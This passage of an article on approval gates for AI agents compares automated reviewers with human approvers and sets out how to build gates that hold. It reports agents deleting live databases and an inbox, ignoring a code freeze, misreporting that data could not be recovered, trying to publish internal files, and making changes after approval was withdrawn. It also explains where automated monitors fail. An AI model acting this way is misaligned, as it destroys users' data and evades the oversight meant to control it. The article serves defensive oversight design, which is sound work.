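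Still, 49 requests are far easier to read carefully than 10,000. A company could send them to someone who knows the data and isn't waiting for the task to finish. By default, Claude Code and Codex instead let the user decide, although both make overruling the software harder than pressing "yes". Claude Code expects the user to name the exact action, and Codex can refuse the retry.

### The case for software

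The best argument for automated review is its consistency. Unlike the testers, the software caught dangerous commands as well late in a session as early on. An automated reviewer also works at night and applies the same built-in rules to new employees and senior engineers.

Software approval can also be fast. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, an engineer started an agent at 10 p.m. and had three proposed code changes to review the next morning. Nobody would stay awake to approve each command, so without software approval, such commands would often go unreviewed.

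A vendor can also improve an automated reviewer for everyone who uses it at once. Anthropic eliminated about half of the misses on Apollo's unseen attacks after a two-week exercise. No study described so far improved a company's human approvers that quickly or showed that the gains carried over to new cases.

Software can catch mistakes that a tired person might miss. Anthropic describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing. Claude chose a role with full administrative control over the whole cloud account, and the software reviewer blocked it. A person skimming the prompt could have mistaken it for a routine access request.

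### The case against

The strongest objection is that the agent and its reviewer may make the same mistake. In Claude Code, both are Claude models, and the reviewer is Claude Sonnet 5 by default. If their training leads both to treat "tidy" as permission to delete, the second model adds little protection. Withholding the agent's explanations keeps them from influencing the reviewer, but both models can still make the same error independently.

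The 17% miss rate comes from 52 actions that an agent had actually attempted, so each miss means both models were wrong. The 11% rate comes from commands that the study planted. The difference is small enough to be chance, but a company should give more weight to tests based on its own agents' mistakes than to tests based on invented ones.

An automated reviewer's mistakes can also spread across a fleet of agents. If 20 agents propose the same bad cleanup on 20 regional customer tables, 20 human approvers might give different answers, and one refusal could alert the others. A single automated reviewer is useful because it is consistent, but that also makes it likely to repeat a mistake many times, perhaps within minutes, so its errors are harder to contain.

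A company also can't hold a model responsible for a bad decision, even if a log shows that the reviewer allowed the deletion. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto told Vorwerck that "you're still responsible for what happens". That is a sensible attitude for an engineer, but it makes people responsible for actions they never saw.

Human approval doesn't fully solve this either. In TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, an executive at the networking company Extreme Networks argues that approval can become a ritual, and that responsibility is hard to assign when something goes wrong. He proposes that people judge outcomes and check that agents stayed within their limits. Reviewing actions afterward would work for a network setting that someone can change back, but it would be too late for an email to 40,000 customers.

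Finally, the vendors have a commercial interest in the answer. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell agents that are more useful when they stop less often, and each supplies the model that decides when to stop them. Anthropic ran or commissioned all the tests of auto mode described here, although it published unflattering results, including the 17% miss rate, and a serious accident would hurt its business too. A company doesn't have to rely on the vendor's figures, because it can test the reviewer with planted requests, as it can its human approvers, and include some that involve its own customer table.

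### What companies still keep for people

Anthropic still wants people to review high-stakes production changes by hand. Its engineers say auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" in such cases.

The three companies in Vorwerck's article are enthusiastic about auto mode, but people at each one still keep some actions for themselves:

- **Nuro.** Kai Zhou, an engineer, uses auto mode for all his coding. When Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he switches to a mode that asks him and reads each review before it goes out. Engineers at the company also block the most dangerous commands outright, such as those that delete a folder and everything inside it.
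- **Gusto.** Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer, leaves auto mode when a session can change production infrastructure or send commands to live services. He then checks each tool call himself.
- **Garner Health.** Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at the healthcare technology company, has told auto mode not to approve Slack messages, emails or other communication with people.

These exceptions cover actions that affect other people or live systems, where a mistake is hard to contain. The examples show that some people who like automated review still see a need for human approval, but they don't show how common the practice is, because Anthropic chose the companies and published their stories.

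Before auto mode existed, Zhou built a prototype that combined the two. It sent each proposed action to a small model, approved the routine 90% automatically, and sent anything sensitive to Slack for a person to review. He dropped the project when auto mode became available. With auto mode, Nuro doesn't have to maintain its own reviewer, but by default a blocked action goes back to the agent instead of to a person on Slack.

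The exceptions also seem to depend heavily on individual judgement. Vorwerck describes Kunsman's decision to switch out of auto mode for production work as his own practice, not a company rule. Unless Gusto has a separate control, a colleague could make the same production change in auto mode, and the software would decide whether the change needed a person's approval.

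## Which actions are worth a person's approval?

An action is worth a person's approval when the harm from a mistake would far outweigh the time spent on review and the reviewer has a realistic chance of catching the mistake. Probably well under 1% of actions in a large fleet of agents meet both conditions. A company can't pick out these actions by listing dangerous tools, because the same tool can do something trivial or disastrous.

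### Where the usual criteria conflict

Companies usually consider five things: whether anyone can undo the action, how much harm a mistake would do, whether the effect leaves the company, how sensitive the data is, and whether the action changes access rights. These often lead to different answers about whether an action needs approval.

| Action | Reason to ask | Reason not to ask | Sensible level |
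|---|---|---|---|
| Email one customer a delivery date | Nobody can recall it | A mistake costs little | Act freely |
| Email a price change to 40,000 customers | Nobody can recall it, and a mistake reaches everyone | The delay, if the news is urgent | Wait for approval |
| Refund $40 | Money leaves the company | The sum is small | Act freely, up to a daily total |
| Read one customer's payment history | The data is sensitive | Nothing changes, and the task may need it | Act freely |
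| Copy every customer's payment history to a file | The data is sensitive and now easy to pass on | Nothing in the database changes | Wait for approval |
| Give an agent administrator rights | The agent could use them to do lasting damage | One click takes them away | Wait for approval |
| Delete 40,000 customer rows | The loss could be large | There may be a backup | Wait for approval |

Most of these conflicts are easier to resolve if the company estimates how much harm a mistake would do, including the work of recovering from it. A backup reduces the harm only if somebody notices the mistake in time, and even then an engineer may need a day to merge last night's backup with today's orders. For a change to access rights, the harm to estimate is the worst that the new rights make possible.

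Anthropic used a single scale of this kind to grade harm in real sessions. A 0 is a fully reversible change to the user's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file. A 7 is damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database, and a 10 is irreversible harm to the whole company, such as leaking all its source code. A company could adapt the scale, though it would have to score deleting one row differently from deleting 40,000.

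AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* offers a simpler baseline. Agents may read without approval, low-risk writes need one reviewer, and payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, possibly from several people. Taken literally, this would let an agent read every customer's payment history without approval but require a person to approve each spelling correction. The three-level scheme in AWS's other guidance, which lets agents take low-risk, reversible actions without approval, suits a fleet better.

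AWS also recommends combining these fixed categories with signals checked when the request is made, such as its frequency, time of day, origin and any recent anomalies. A 3 a.m. deletion by an agent that has never deleted anything deserves more suspicion than the same deletion during a monthly cleanup.

### Why the name of a tool is too coarse

Programmers "push" code when they send their changes to a shared repository. Pushing to their team's private repository is routine, but pushing the same changes to a public one can leak the company's code. A company that required approval for every push would interrupt its engineers all day, but without any approvals it would have no protection against a leak.

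Anthropic therefore has auto mode's reviewer check whether the destination is public, private or trusted before a push runs. Anthropic describes an internal case in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The reviewer blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next.

Sometimes an action's danger depends on the current state of the system. For example, `git reset --hard` discards changes that a programmer hasn't yet saved to the project's history. If there are no such changes, it discards nothing. The reviewer now receives information about whether there are any before it judges the command.

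A useful rule therefore specifies the operation, what it acts on, where the result goes and how much it affects. For the retail company, that means "deleting more than 1,000 rows from the customer table" rather than "using the database tool".

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* warns that a coarse classification blocks safe actions, while a very fine one becomes a burden to maintain. For example, somebody has to update a rule that names 60 tables whenever an engineer adds another. A company could start with a few broad rules and split one only when approvers keep seeing the same harmless request.

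A language model could make finer distinctions with fewer written rules, but AWS advises against relying on one that reads the same untrusted content as the request, because planted text could affect its output. AWS recommends letting fixed rules decide, with a model's assessment as an optional input that those rules check again.

Fixed rules can count rows and check whether a repository is public, but they can't easily detect a trade secret in a paragraph. One compromise is to let a model move an action to a stricter approval level but never to a looser one.

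### When small actions add up

An approval threshold for single actions doesn't limit their total. Suppose an agent may refund up to $50 without approval. If it misreads the returns policy and refunds $40 to each of 2,000 customers overnight, the company loses $80,000 without any refund reaching the threshold.

Anthropic had a similar near miss. Stopping one process is ordinary maintenance, but in a long session Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (small units of running software). It also queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. The reviewer blocked these commands before they ran.

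*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* notes that actions can be "individually safe but collectively dangerous" and proposes containing them with layers of limits, including rate limits and budget caps. A cap stops the agent outright, but a company can also use a running total to decide when the agent must ask for approval. The refund agent could work freely until the day's refunds reached $5,000, then wait for a person, who would see 125 refunds with the same questionable reason.

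The total should belong to the thing at risk, such as the refund account or the customer table, and not to each agent.

Totals don't catch every dangerous combination of actions. In Hossain and colleagues' invoice example, an agent copied confidential rows into a file and later asked to send that file to an auditor. Neither step was large, so a rule for that case has to track where the data came from, for instance by marking any file that contains raw invoice rows and requiring approval before it leaves the company.

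### When a gate pays for itself

A rough calculation can show whether a gate is worth having. For one kind of action, let:

- *p* be the chance that a proposed action is harmful
- *L* be the loss if a harmful action runs
- *d* be the catch rate
- *c* be the cost of reviewing one request
- *w* be the expected cost of wrongly stopping a sound action, which is the chance that the approver refuses it multiplied by the cost of that refusal

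Without a gate, the expected loss per action is p × L. With a gate, only the harmful actions that the approver misses still run, so the expected loss falls to p × (1 − d) × L. The gate therefore saves p × d × L. In return, the company pays c for every request and w for the sound ones, which make up a share of 1 − p. The gate pays when:

**p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × w**

Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, a harmful action costs $50,000, and a review costs $2, which is two minutes of someone's time at $60 an hour. Assume for now that approvers never refuse a sound action, so w is zero. The benefit then depends on the catch rate:

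| Who reviews | Catch rate | Loss avoided per request | After the $2 review | Loss at which the gate breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers, on average | 13.6% | $6.80 | $4.80 gain | about $14,700 |
| The testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | $2.50 | $0.50 gain | $40,000 |
| The testers behind an automated reviewer | adds 0.6 points | $0.28 | $1.72 loss | about $351,000 |
| Hossain and colleagues' volunteers with the best prompt | 75.8% | $37.90 | $35.90 gain | about $2,600 |

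The third row counts only the six commands that the testers caught and the software missed. At that rate, approval by a person who knows no more than the software isn't worth the cost, even with $50,000 at stake.

A person who knows more than the software could change that result. Suppose the head of customer data catches half of what the software misses, because the software doesn't account for customers who order by telephone. That adds about 5.5 points to the catch rate, worth $2.75 per request, which makes the gate worth its cost again. AWS similarly recommends pausing an agent only where human judgment changes the outcome.

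The catch rates in the table come from experiments on coding commands and prepared cases rather than a company's own requests. The other inputs are assumptions. The result is especially sensitive to p, the share of actions that are harmful, which hardly any company knows. If only one action in 10,000 is harmful, the $6.80 falls to $0.68 and the gate loses money.

Setting w to zero also overstates the gate's value. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 14.2% of good requests with the best prompt and 8.3% with the simplest. If each wrong refusal costs $100 in delay and rework, the gate is worth about $22 per request with the best prompt and about $12 with the simplest. The best prompt is worth more until a wrong refusal costs roughly $260.

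A rough estimate is enough to justify reviewing the deletion of 40,000 customer records. The instruction "Tidy the database" is so vague that the chance of a mistake might be one in ten. If 2,000 of those customers order by telephone and each is worth $100, deleting them by mistake would lose the company $200,000. Even at the testers' catch rate, a review would save $2,720 on average, far more than an hour of the head of customer data's time would cost.

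Under the formula, a certain loss of $50 is as bad as a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $50,000. That is reasonable for losses a company can absorb many times over. But an action that could bankrupt the company or injure somebody should have an approval gate even when the formula doesn't justify one.

The arithmetic also leaves out alternatives to an approval gate. If the database tool marked customers as inactive and deleted them only after 30 days, a mistaken cleanup might cost $500 to reverse instead of $50,000. At a catch rate of 13.6% and a risk of one in 1,000, approval would then save about seven cents. If a company can make an action reversible, it should usually do so before adding a gate.

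### Each new gate weakens the others

The formula covers one gate at a time, but the same person may answer requests from many gates. The testers caught less as a session went on, so an extra request can make an approver worse at judging the rest.

Suppose an approver handles 20 serious requests a day, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a $50,000 loss. If the approver catches 17% of the harmful ones, as the testers did early on, the approval gates prevent an expected $170 of loss a day and cost $40 in review time, for a net gain of $130.

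A cautious administrator then adds 60 minor requests a day to the queue, each with the same chance of harm but only $2,000 at stake. Assume the longer queue lowers the approver's average catch rate to 10%. Review now avoids $100 of loss on the serious requests and $12 on the minor ones but costs $160, so the daily gain of $130 becomes a loss of $48.

Reviewing a minor request prevents 20 cents of loss but costs $2, plus about $1.17 because it weakens protection against serious mistakes. A new gate has to prevent enough loss to cover both costs.

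The 10% is an assumption, but even if the catch rate stayed at 17%, each minor gate in this example would cost $2 in review and avoid only 34 cents of loss.

### How many requests people can handle

Suppose a company runs 500 agents that each take 200 actions a day, or 100,000 in total. If 1% of those actions need approval, people receive 1,000 requests a day. At two minutes each, reviewing them takes about 33 hours, enough to occupy four people full-time.

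If one request in 1,000 is harmful, this team would receive one harmful request a day. At the testers' average catch rate, the team would stop about one a week and approve the others. It would need more than 20 approvers to keep each person below 50 requests a day.

Two minutes per request is also an assumption. The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study took a median of 16 to 39 seconds, depending on the prompt. At 39 seconds each, the 1,000 requests would take just under 11 hours. But those volunteers had all the relevant facts in front of them, and someone who has to find out which customers order by telephone may need much longer than two minutes.

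It is therefore safer to start with how much time approvers have. Three approvers who can each spare half an hour a day can handle 45 two-minute requests a day, or about one action in 2,200. The company can rank possible gates by the loss each would prevent per minute of review, then add them in that order until the 90 minutes are used up. If an action left without a gate still seems too dangerous to run unapproved, the company has to hire more approvers, make the action reversible or forbid it.

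Averages can also hide a backlog. Many agents run scheduled jobs overnight, so half of the day's requests may be waiting when the first approver arrives. AWS advises monitoring the length of the approval queue, which would quickly reveal the backlog.

Standing approvals reduce the number of requests by letting a person approve a pattern once. AWS considers them useful for routine work if each covers a specific command, set of parameters or resource, and someone can audit and revoke it. Higher-risk actions should either be excluded or need fresh confirmation at set intervals. AWS says companies should never approve all future actions of a type without limiting their details, which is what many "always allow" buttons do.

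### What approval costs in practice

The two minutes an approver spends reading are often the smallest part of the cost. If a request waits an hour and an engineer on $60 an hour can't continue without the result, c rises from $2 to $62. At a risk of one in 1,000 and a loss of $50,000, the gate would lose money at every catch rate in the table above. Gates cost much less when the agent can do other work while it waits.

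Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode, according to Vorwerck, which gives some idea of how often manual prompts break up the work. Anthropic also reports that, at companies on its Team and Enterprise plans, users who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase).

That 25% may overstate what auto mode achieves. Early adopters may already have been the most productive users, and more pull requests don't necessarily mean more useful work. The comparison is also with a mode that asks before most commands, so it helps estimate what a company might gain by dropping routine prompts but is little help in estimating how much a few serious gates would slow work down.

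Experience at Gusto suggests that narrow checks interrupt few sessions. According to Vorwerck, the company's own analysis found that auto mode blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions since mid-May. Chad Kunsman, the Gusto engineer who switches out of auto mode for production work, uses reasoning similar to the formula above, but without numbers. He weighs the time he would save against the mistakes the agent could plausibly make and how catastrophic they would be.

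Software companies argued about approval long before they had AI agents. Many required an outside manager or a committee, often called a change advisory board, to approve each change to live systems. Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim studied this practice as part of DORA, a long-running research programme on how organisations build and operate software.

The 2018 book *Accelerate*, quoted in sysdesign-wiki's *External approval ineffectiveness*, reported that organisations with external approval took longer to deliver changes, released less often and recovered more slowly from failures. External approval "had no correlation with change fail rate", the share of changes that caused a failure. According to sysdesign-wiki, the book concluded that external approval was worse than no approval process. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* adds that organisations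 with formal external approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers.

In the formula, these boards seem to have had a high c and a d close to zero. They could delay a bad change but could seldom recognise one, because they were far from the work.

The research is historical and concerns changes made by people. It also rests on correlations. An organisation with fragile systems may introduce a board because its changes keep failing, which could hide a real benefit of having one. Software teams can often reverse a bad release, but some agent actions can't be undone.

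Still, it is a strong reason not to send every agent's request to a central committee. The head of customer data is also outside the analyst's team but, unlike a committee that meets once a week, knows the table and will have to deal with any damage.

Companies can check whether they are repeating the old mistake with their own gates. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* suggests measuring the share of low-, medium- and high-risk changes that need manual approval, and how long changes wait for it. If low-risk actions make up most of the queue, the company is requiring approval for the wrong actions.

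### Letting a gate loosen with evidence

A company may not know how risky an action is when it first lets agents perform it. It can start by requiring approval for every case, then relax the rule as evidence accumulates. Utah is trying this with medical prescriptions.

In October 2026 the state allowed Nolla Health's AI to write initial acne prescriptions with three stages of physician review, as reported by Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's description of the stages:

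| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before it reaches the patient | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect | None given |

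Only the first stage is an approval gate. To move on, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

The choice of acne follows the usual criteria. Nolla calls the treatment well understood and low-risk. Its chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that human clinicians handle any medicine that isn't applied to the skin (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*).

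The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) binds Nolla to the safeguards in its proposal for 12 months, and all the parties must sign any amendment. Nolla also can't use its terms of service to escape liability for harm caused by the AI's output, which gives it more reason to keep an approval gate that prevents such harm.

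The numbers of patients are weaker evidence than they seem. If 100 cases pass without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, the chance of 100 cases without an error is 0.97^100, or about 5%. The 3% figure is called the 95% upper bound, and when no errors are observed, it is roughly three divided by the number of cases.

| Cases without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Chance of such a record if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
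|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 3% | 90% |
| 250 | about 1.2% | 78% |
| 500 | about 0.6% | 61% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 5% |

If one action in 1,000 is harmful, as assumed earlier, a company would probably see no harmful actions in its first 500. It might then remove the approval gate and make its first $50,000 mistake soon afterwards.

Fadul told KSL that Nolla had also tested the system on over 10,000 cases before its first patients. If the system had made no errors, the upper bound on its error rate would be about 0.03%. But Fadul didn't give an error rate, and real patients may differ from test cases.

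These bounds also hold only if reviewers notice every error. Suppose reviewers catch only 13.6% of harmful actions and have refused none of the first 500. The rate of errors they would catch is at most about 0.6%, but the rate of all errors could be as high as 4.4%. A long run of approvals from inattentive reviewers is therefore very weak evidence for removing a gate. Two physicians judging each prescription independently should catch many more errors, and a company could similarly have two people independently review the first cases of a new action.

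In an earlier Utah pilot, Doctronic's AI has been renewing existing prescriptions for chronic conditions since January 2026. ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's renewal decisions in the first months, and that agreement rose to 97% after a second physician's review. Whether the AI would pass Nolla's 95% test therefore depends on who is judging.

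Those results came from Doctronic's own physicians and a small sample, and the state has started an independent review, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In April, Utah's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*.

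Companies should still copy one feature of Doctronic's rules. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that physicians must review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI may renew drugs in that class on its own. A good record with one class therefore doesn't loosen the rules for another. Similarly, 500 correct refunds don't show that an agent can safely delete customer records. The count should also restart when a company changes the model, since the new one may make different mistakes.

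Both pilots keep checking about 10% of prescriptions after approval is no longer required. Sampling takes much less work than approving every prescription, but it finds rare errors slowly. If an AI makes six bad prescriptions in a month, a 10% sample has only about an even chance of including any of them. Nolla also requires a physician to review every side effect, which should catch some of the errors the sample misses, but only after the patient has been harmed.

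Loosening therefore works best for actions that happen often and do little harm when they go wrong, because frequent actions produce evidence quickly. A company that makes ten large customer deletions a month would need 25 years to collect 3,000 cases, so it should keep that gate however good the record looks.

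## What must a gate do so that an approval holds?

An approval holds only if the action that runs is the one an authorized person agreed to and the agent couldn't have produced the agreement itself. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) proposes these two conditions as a test and audits ten runtimes, the software kits that developers use to run agents. In four of the eight cases where this could be measured, the action could be changed between approval and execution.

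*Human-in-the-Loop Approvals* (Holloran, 2026) shows that a developer can make an agent pause with one line of code. That line doesn't determine who answers the approval request, what they see, or whether their answer still applies when the action runs.

### A rule in the prompt is not a gate

In July 2025 the tech entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. According to Fortune (2025), the project was under a "code and action freeze", and the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. Evidently nothing outside the model enforced the freeze or the instructions.

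The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't reverse the deletion, but he recovered the data by hand. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, improving its recovery tools and working on a mode in which the agent only plans. Unlike the instruction, the separation prevents deletion regardless of what the agent has read or forgotten, because the agent has no access to the live database.

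An agent can lose an instruction to wait for approval, as happened in February 2026. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an agent built on OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete and to wait for her approval before acting. Fortune (2026) reported that this arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, so the software shortened the conversation to fit the model's memory and lost her instruction. The agent then deleted her inbox while she typed "STOP OPENCLAW" on her phone. In a post quoted by Willison, she described running to her computer to stop it.

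A more obedient model wouldn't have helped, because the model no longer had the instruction. A company also can't rely on someone watching the agent to stop it in time. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports that in April 2026 a coding agent working on a routine task deleted the entire production database of PocketOS, a company that serves car rental firms, in about nine seconds.

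### The deletion, step by step

At 1.40 p.m. the analyst's agent proposes to delete 40,000 inactive customers. In a well-built gate, the request goes through eight steps:

1. The harness intercepts the call. The agent's own database login has no right to delete customer rows, and only the gate's login does. Otherwise the agent could go around the harness with a script.
2. A policy engine checks the call against the company's rule that the table's owner must approve any deletion of more than 1,000 customer rows. The gate first counts the matching rows itself, because a one-line command can look small.
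3. The gate saves a snapshot of the exact request, including a list of the 40,000 customers, so that the agent can't alter the request while somebody is reading it.
4. The gate looks up the table's owner and sends the request to the head of customer data. If it simply asked whoever started the agent, the analyst would be approving their own request.
5. The head of customer data signs in again and approves at 2.05 p.m. The fresh sign-in keeps the agent, or a colleague at an unlocked laptop, from answering in that person's name.
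6. Just before the deletion runs, the gate checks that the approval is still valid and still fits the table. Without this check, an approval could outlive the facts behind it.
7. The database deletes the rows and marks the approval as used in a single operation, so that a retry can't use it again.
8. The gate records the request, the decision and the result in a log that the agent can't edit. Without the log, the company couldn't prove later who had agreed to what.

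The saved request might look like this, with the hash shortened:

```json
{
  "request_id": "R-7731",
  "action": "delete_rows",
  "table": "production.customers",
  "condition": "last_login < '2023-12-01'",
  "row_count": 40000,
  "row_list_hash": "sha256:9c41...",
  "rule": "customer-deletions-over-1000, version 4",
  "started_by": "analyst",
  "requested_by": ["cleanup-agent", "database-subagent"],
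  "send_to": "owner of production.customers",
  "answer_by": "2026-12-01T17:40:00Z"
}
```

The decision record refers back to it:

```json
{
  "request_id": "R-7731",
  "request_hash": "sha256:e07b...",
  "decision": "approved",
  "approver": "head of customer data",
  "signed_in_at": "2026-12-01T14:04:20Z",
  "decided_at": "2026-12-01T14:05:00Z",
  "run_before": "2026-12-01T14:20:00Z",
  "uses_allowed": 1,
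  "signature": "b64:Kd3f..."
}
```

A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from data. If anyone changes a single character of the request, its hash no longer matches the one in the decision record. Several of the fields resemble those in *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), a draft format. In that format, the approver signs a hash of the exact action with a key that the operator of the approval system doesn't have, so the operator can deliver requests but can't forge the approver's answer.

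### When 40,000 rows become 90,000

At 1.55 p.m., while the request is waiting, a colleague imports 50,000 customers from a chain that the retailer has bought. None of them has logged in for three years. Ten minutes later, the head of customer data approves the deletion of 40,000 rows, but the same command would now delete 90,000.

Saving the command doesn't prevent this. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a system that restores the saved call after approval so that its parameters can't change. Here the parameters are the same, but the table has changed. A hash of the command would still match, so the approval has to cover the command's effect as well as its text.

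One solution is to cap the number of rows deleted. The gate runs the deletion inside a transaction, a group of changes that the database makes all together or not at all, and cancels it if more than 40,000 rows are affected. This is simple, but it can't detect a change in which customers are deleted. If 500 customers log in during the wait and 500 others become inactive, the total is still 40,000.

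For deletions, it is better to approve the list. The gate deletes only customers who were on the saved list and are still inactive, so the 50,000 imported rows stay. If 300 people on the list have logged in since, the gate deletes the other 39,700, all of whom the approver agreed to delete. The list can safely shrink between the approval and the deletion, provided the request said it might, but it must never grow. The gate should probably also notify the head of customer data about the import, which may be a reason to reconsider the whole cleanup.

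*ZeroGate* (2026) is stricter and requires a new approval whenever the content of the action changes, even though this wastes the work already done. That suits a payment, where any change to the amount matters. The owner of a customer table that changes often could get the same request repeatedly if the rule covered every row.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories for commercial products (Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code) in which an approval didn't cover what ran. All 17 problems have since been fixed. In 12 of them, nothing had changed after the approval, but the product did something other than what the person had approved, such as running a command in a different folder. In the other five, the approval remained in effect after a change that should have cancelled it. In one of these, somebody could rewrite a script after it was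 approved, and in another, a queued action still ran after the company had tightened its policy. The request above includes the version of the rule because of cases like the last one.

### Checking again at the moment of execution

Santos-Grueiro found that the approval features of two widely used kits, LangChain and OpenHands, run an approved call without rereading the approval or checking whether anything else has changed. If the head of customer data withdraws the approval at 2.10 p.m., an agent that resumes at 2.12 would still make the call.

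Agents can't be relied on to notice. Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks and told them to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on. Each model had 36 runs of each kind:

| | Unauthorised changes with no notice | Unauthorised changes after a notice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 |
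| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 |

The fifth model, Claude Fable 5, behaved similarly in the runs its provider didn't refuse. It made 17 unauthorised changes in 22 runs without a notice and none in 23 runs with one.

In many runs the agent had no means of learning about the change, so this isn't mainly disobedience. But in 14 of the 36, the agent's ordinary tools could have revealed the change, and GPT-5.6 Sol still made 8 unauthorised changes and Sonnet 9. Notices helped the stronger models a great deal but helped Qwen less, partly because it often sent its own change before a notice could arrive.

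When the service that makes the change also checks the approval, it prevents unauthorised changes by design, whatever the model does. Speed is not a good reason to omit the check. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, it added an average of less than a thousandth of a second to an operation that took about a twentieth of a second.

Santos-Grueiro's rule is that a single approval must satisfy every condition. Suppose the head of customer data approved the deletion before the import, then approved a second version for all 90,000 rows and withdrew it a minute later. A gate that checks each condition separately could find that the first approval is still live and that the second fits the current table. It could then allow the deletion even though nobody currently approves deleting all 90,000 rows.

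Approvals and customer records often live in different systems, which makes it hard to check them together at the same moment. Both Santos-Grueiro and *ZeroGate* use a short-lived pass that is valid for one exact action. In Santos-Grueiro's version, the approval service issues the pass and the database uses it up while making the change. But a pass already issued can still work after the approver withdraws approval, for up to five minutes if passes last that long.

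### One approval, one use

An approved action may run more than once. A worker may delete the rows and crash before recording that it has finished, which leads the system to retry, or an approver may double-click. A second deletion could remove other customers' rows if the saved condition now matches them, and a repeated payment is plainly worse.

In five of the cases that Kodathala and colleagues tested, a runtime used an approval only once in normal operation but ran the approved action again after somebody restored an earlier saved state. The approval had no identity of its own, so the restored system had no record of having used it.

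The simplest remedy is step 7, where the deletion and the "used" mark succeed or fail together. This works only if both are in the same database. For a payment through an outside bank, the gate can attach a unique key to the request so that the receiving system ignores repeats. If the same key arrives again within a set period (24 hours by default), Pan and Hou's system returns the first result. *ZeroGate* records the pass as used before the request goes out. A crash between those two steps may leave an approved action undone, which is usually better than doing it twice.

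Even a gate that works correctly will sometimes let through a deletion that the approver should have refused. After the PocketOS incident, the company's cloud provider recovered the data and extended its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Such a delay protects against mistaken approvals as well as agents that act out of control.

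### What the approver's screen shows

The screen must show the action's real parameters and effects, computed by the gate's own code, because the agent's description can mislead. Holloran gives the example of "Refund $940.00 of $94.00", which a reviewer would question at once. For the deletion, the screen should show the table, the number of customers, a few sample rows and how many of the 40,000 have ordered by telephone.

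It should also identify the record. In *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, Sohail and Haider (2026) ran 25 trials in a business application with their safety layers on and again with them off. With the layers off, two changes to the wrong record passed all the application's own checks because the user had permission and the data was in the right form. Permission checks can't detect that the agent has picked the wrong one of two customers with similar names. With the layers on, the system asked which customer the user meant, and no unsafe action ran.

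The agent completed 23 of the 25 tasks with the layers and 17 without them, partly because specific error messages helped it correct itself. The sample is small, but the result suggests that safety checks needn't reduce useful work.

AWS advises saving the full context before notifying the reviewer, and showing it in the same authenticated place where the reviewer answers. A reviewer who gets only a chat message with two buttons will tend to press one without looking further.

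### Who may approve

Nobody should approve their own request, but this rule is easy to get wrong with agents. Schrock's draft forbids the "initiator" of an action from approving it, but defines the initiator as whatever proposes the action, typically an agent. Read literally, this still lets the analyst who started the agent approve the action. A company should extend the ban to the person who started the agent, so if the head of customer data started it, someone else has to decide.

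The ban also needs a technical safeguard. Agents often run under their user's login, so an agent that the head of customer data uses for other work might be able to open the approval page and press the button. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for agents' access to tools, therefore requires that an agent's credentials never be enough to approve a high-risk change.

*The Ticket That Tells the Agent What to Do* (Stevens, 2026), which describes a support agent that drafts emails, adds the requirement of a recent sign-in. One hash ties each approval to the employee, the task, the customer's ticket, and the exact message and recipients. The employee using the agent is also the one who approves, which is reasonable for one reply to one customer but not for changes to a shared table. Instead of using a gate for replies that contain account data, the design has the agent draft them and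 an employee send them.

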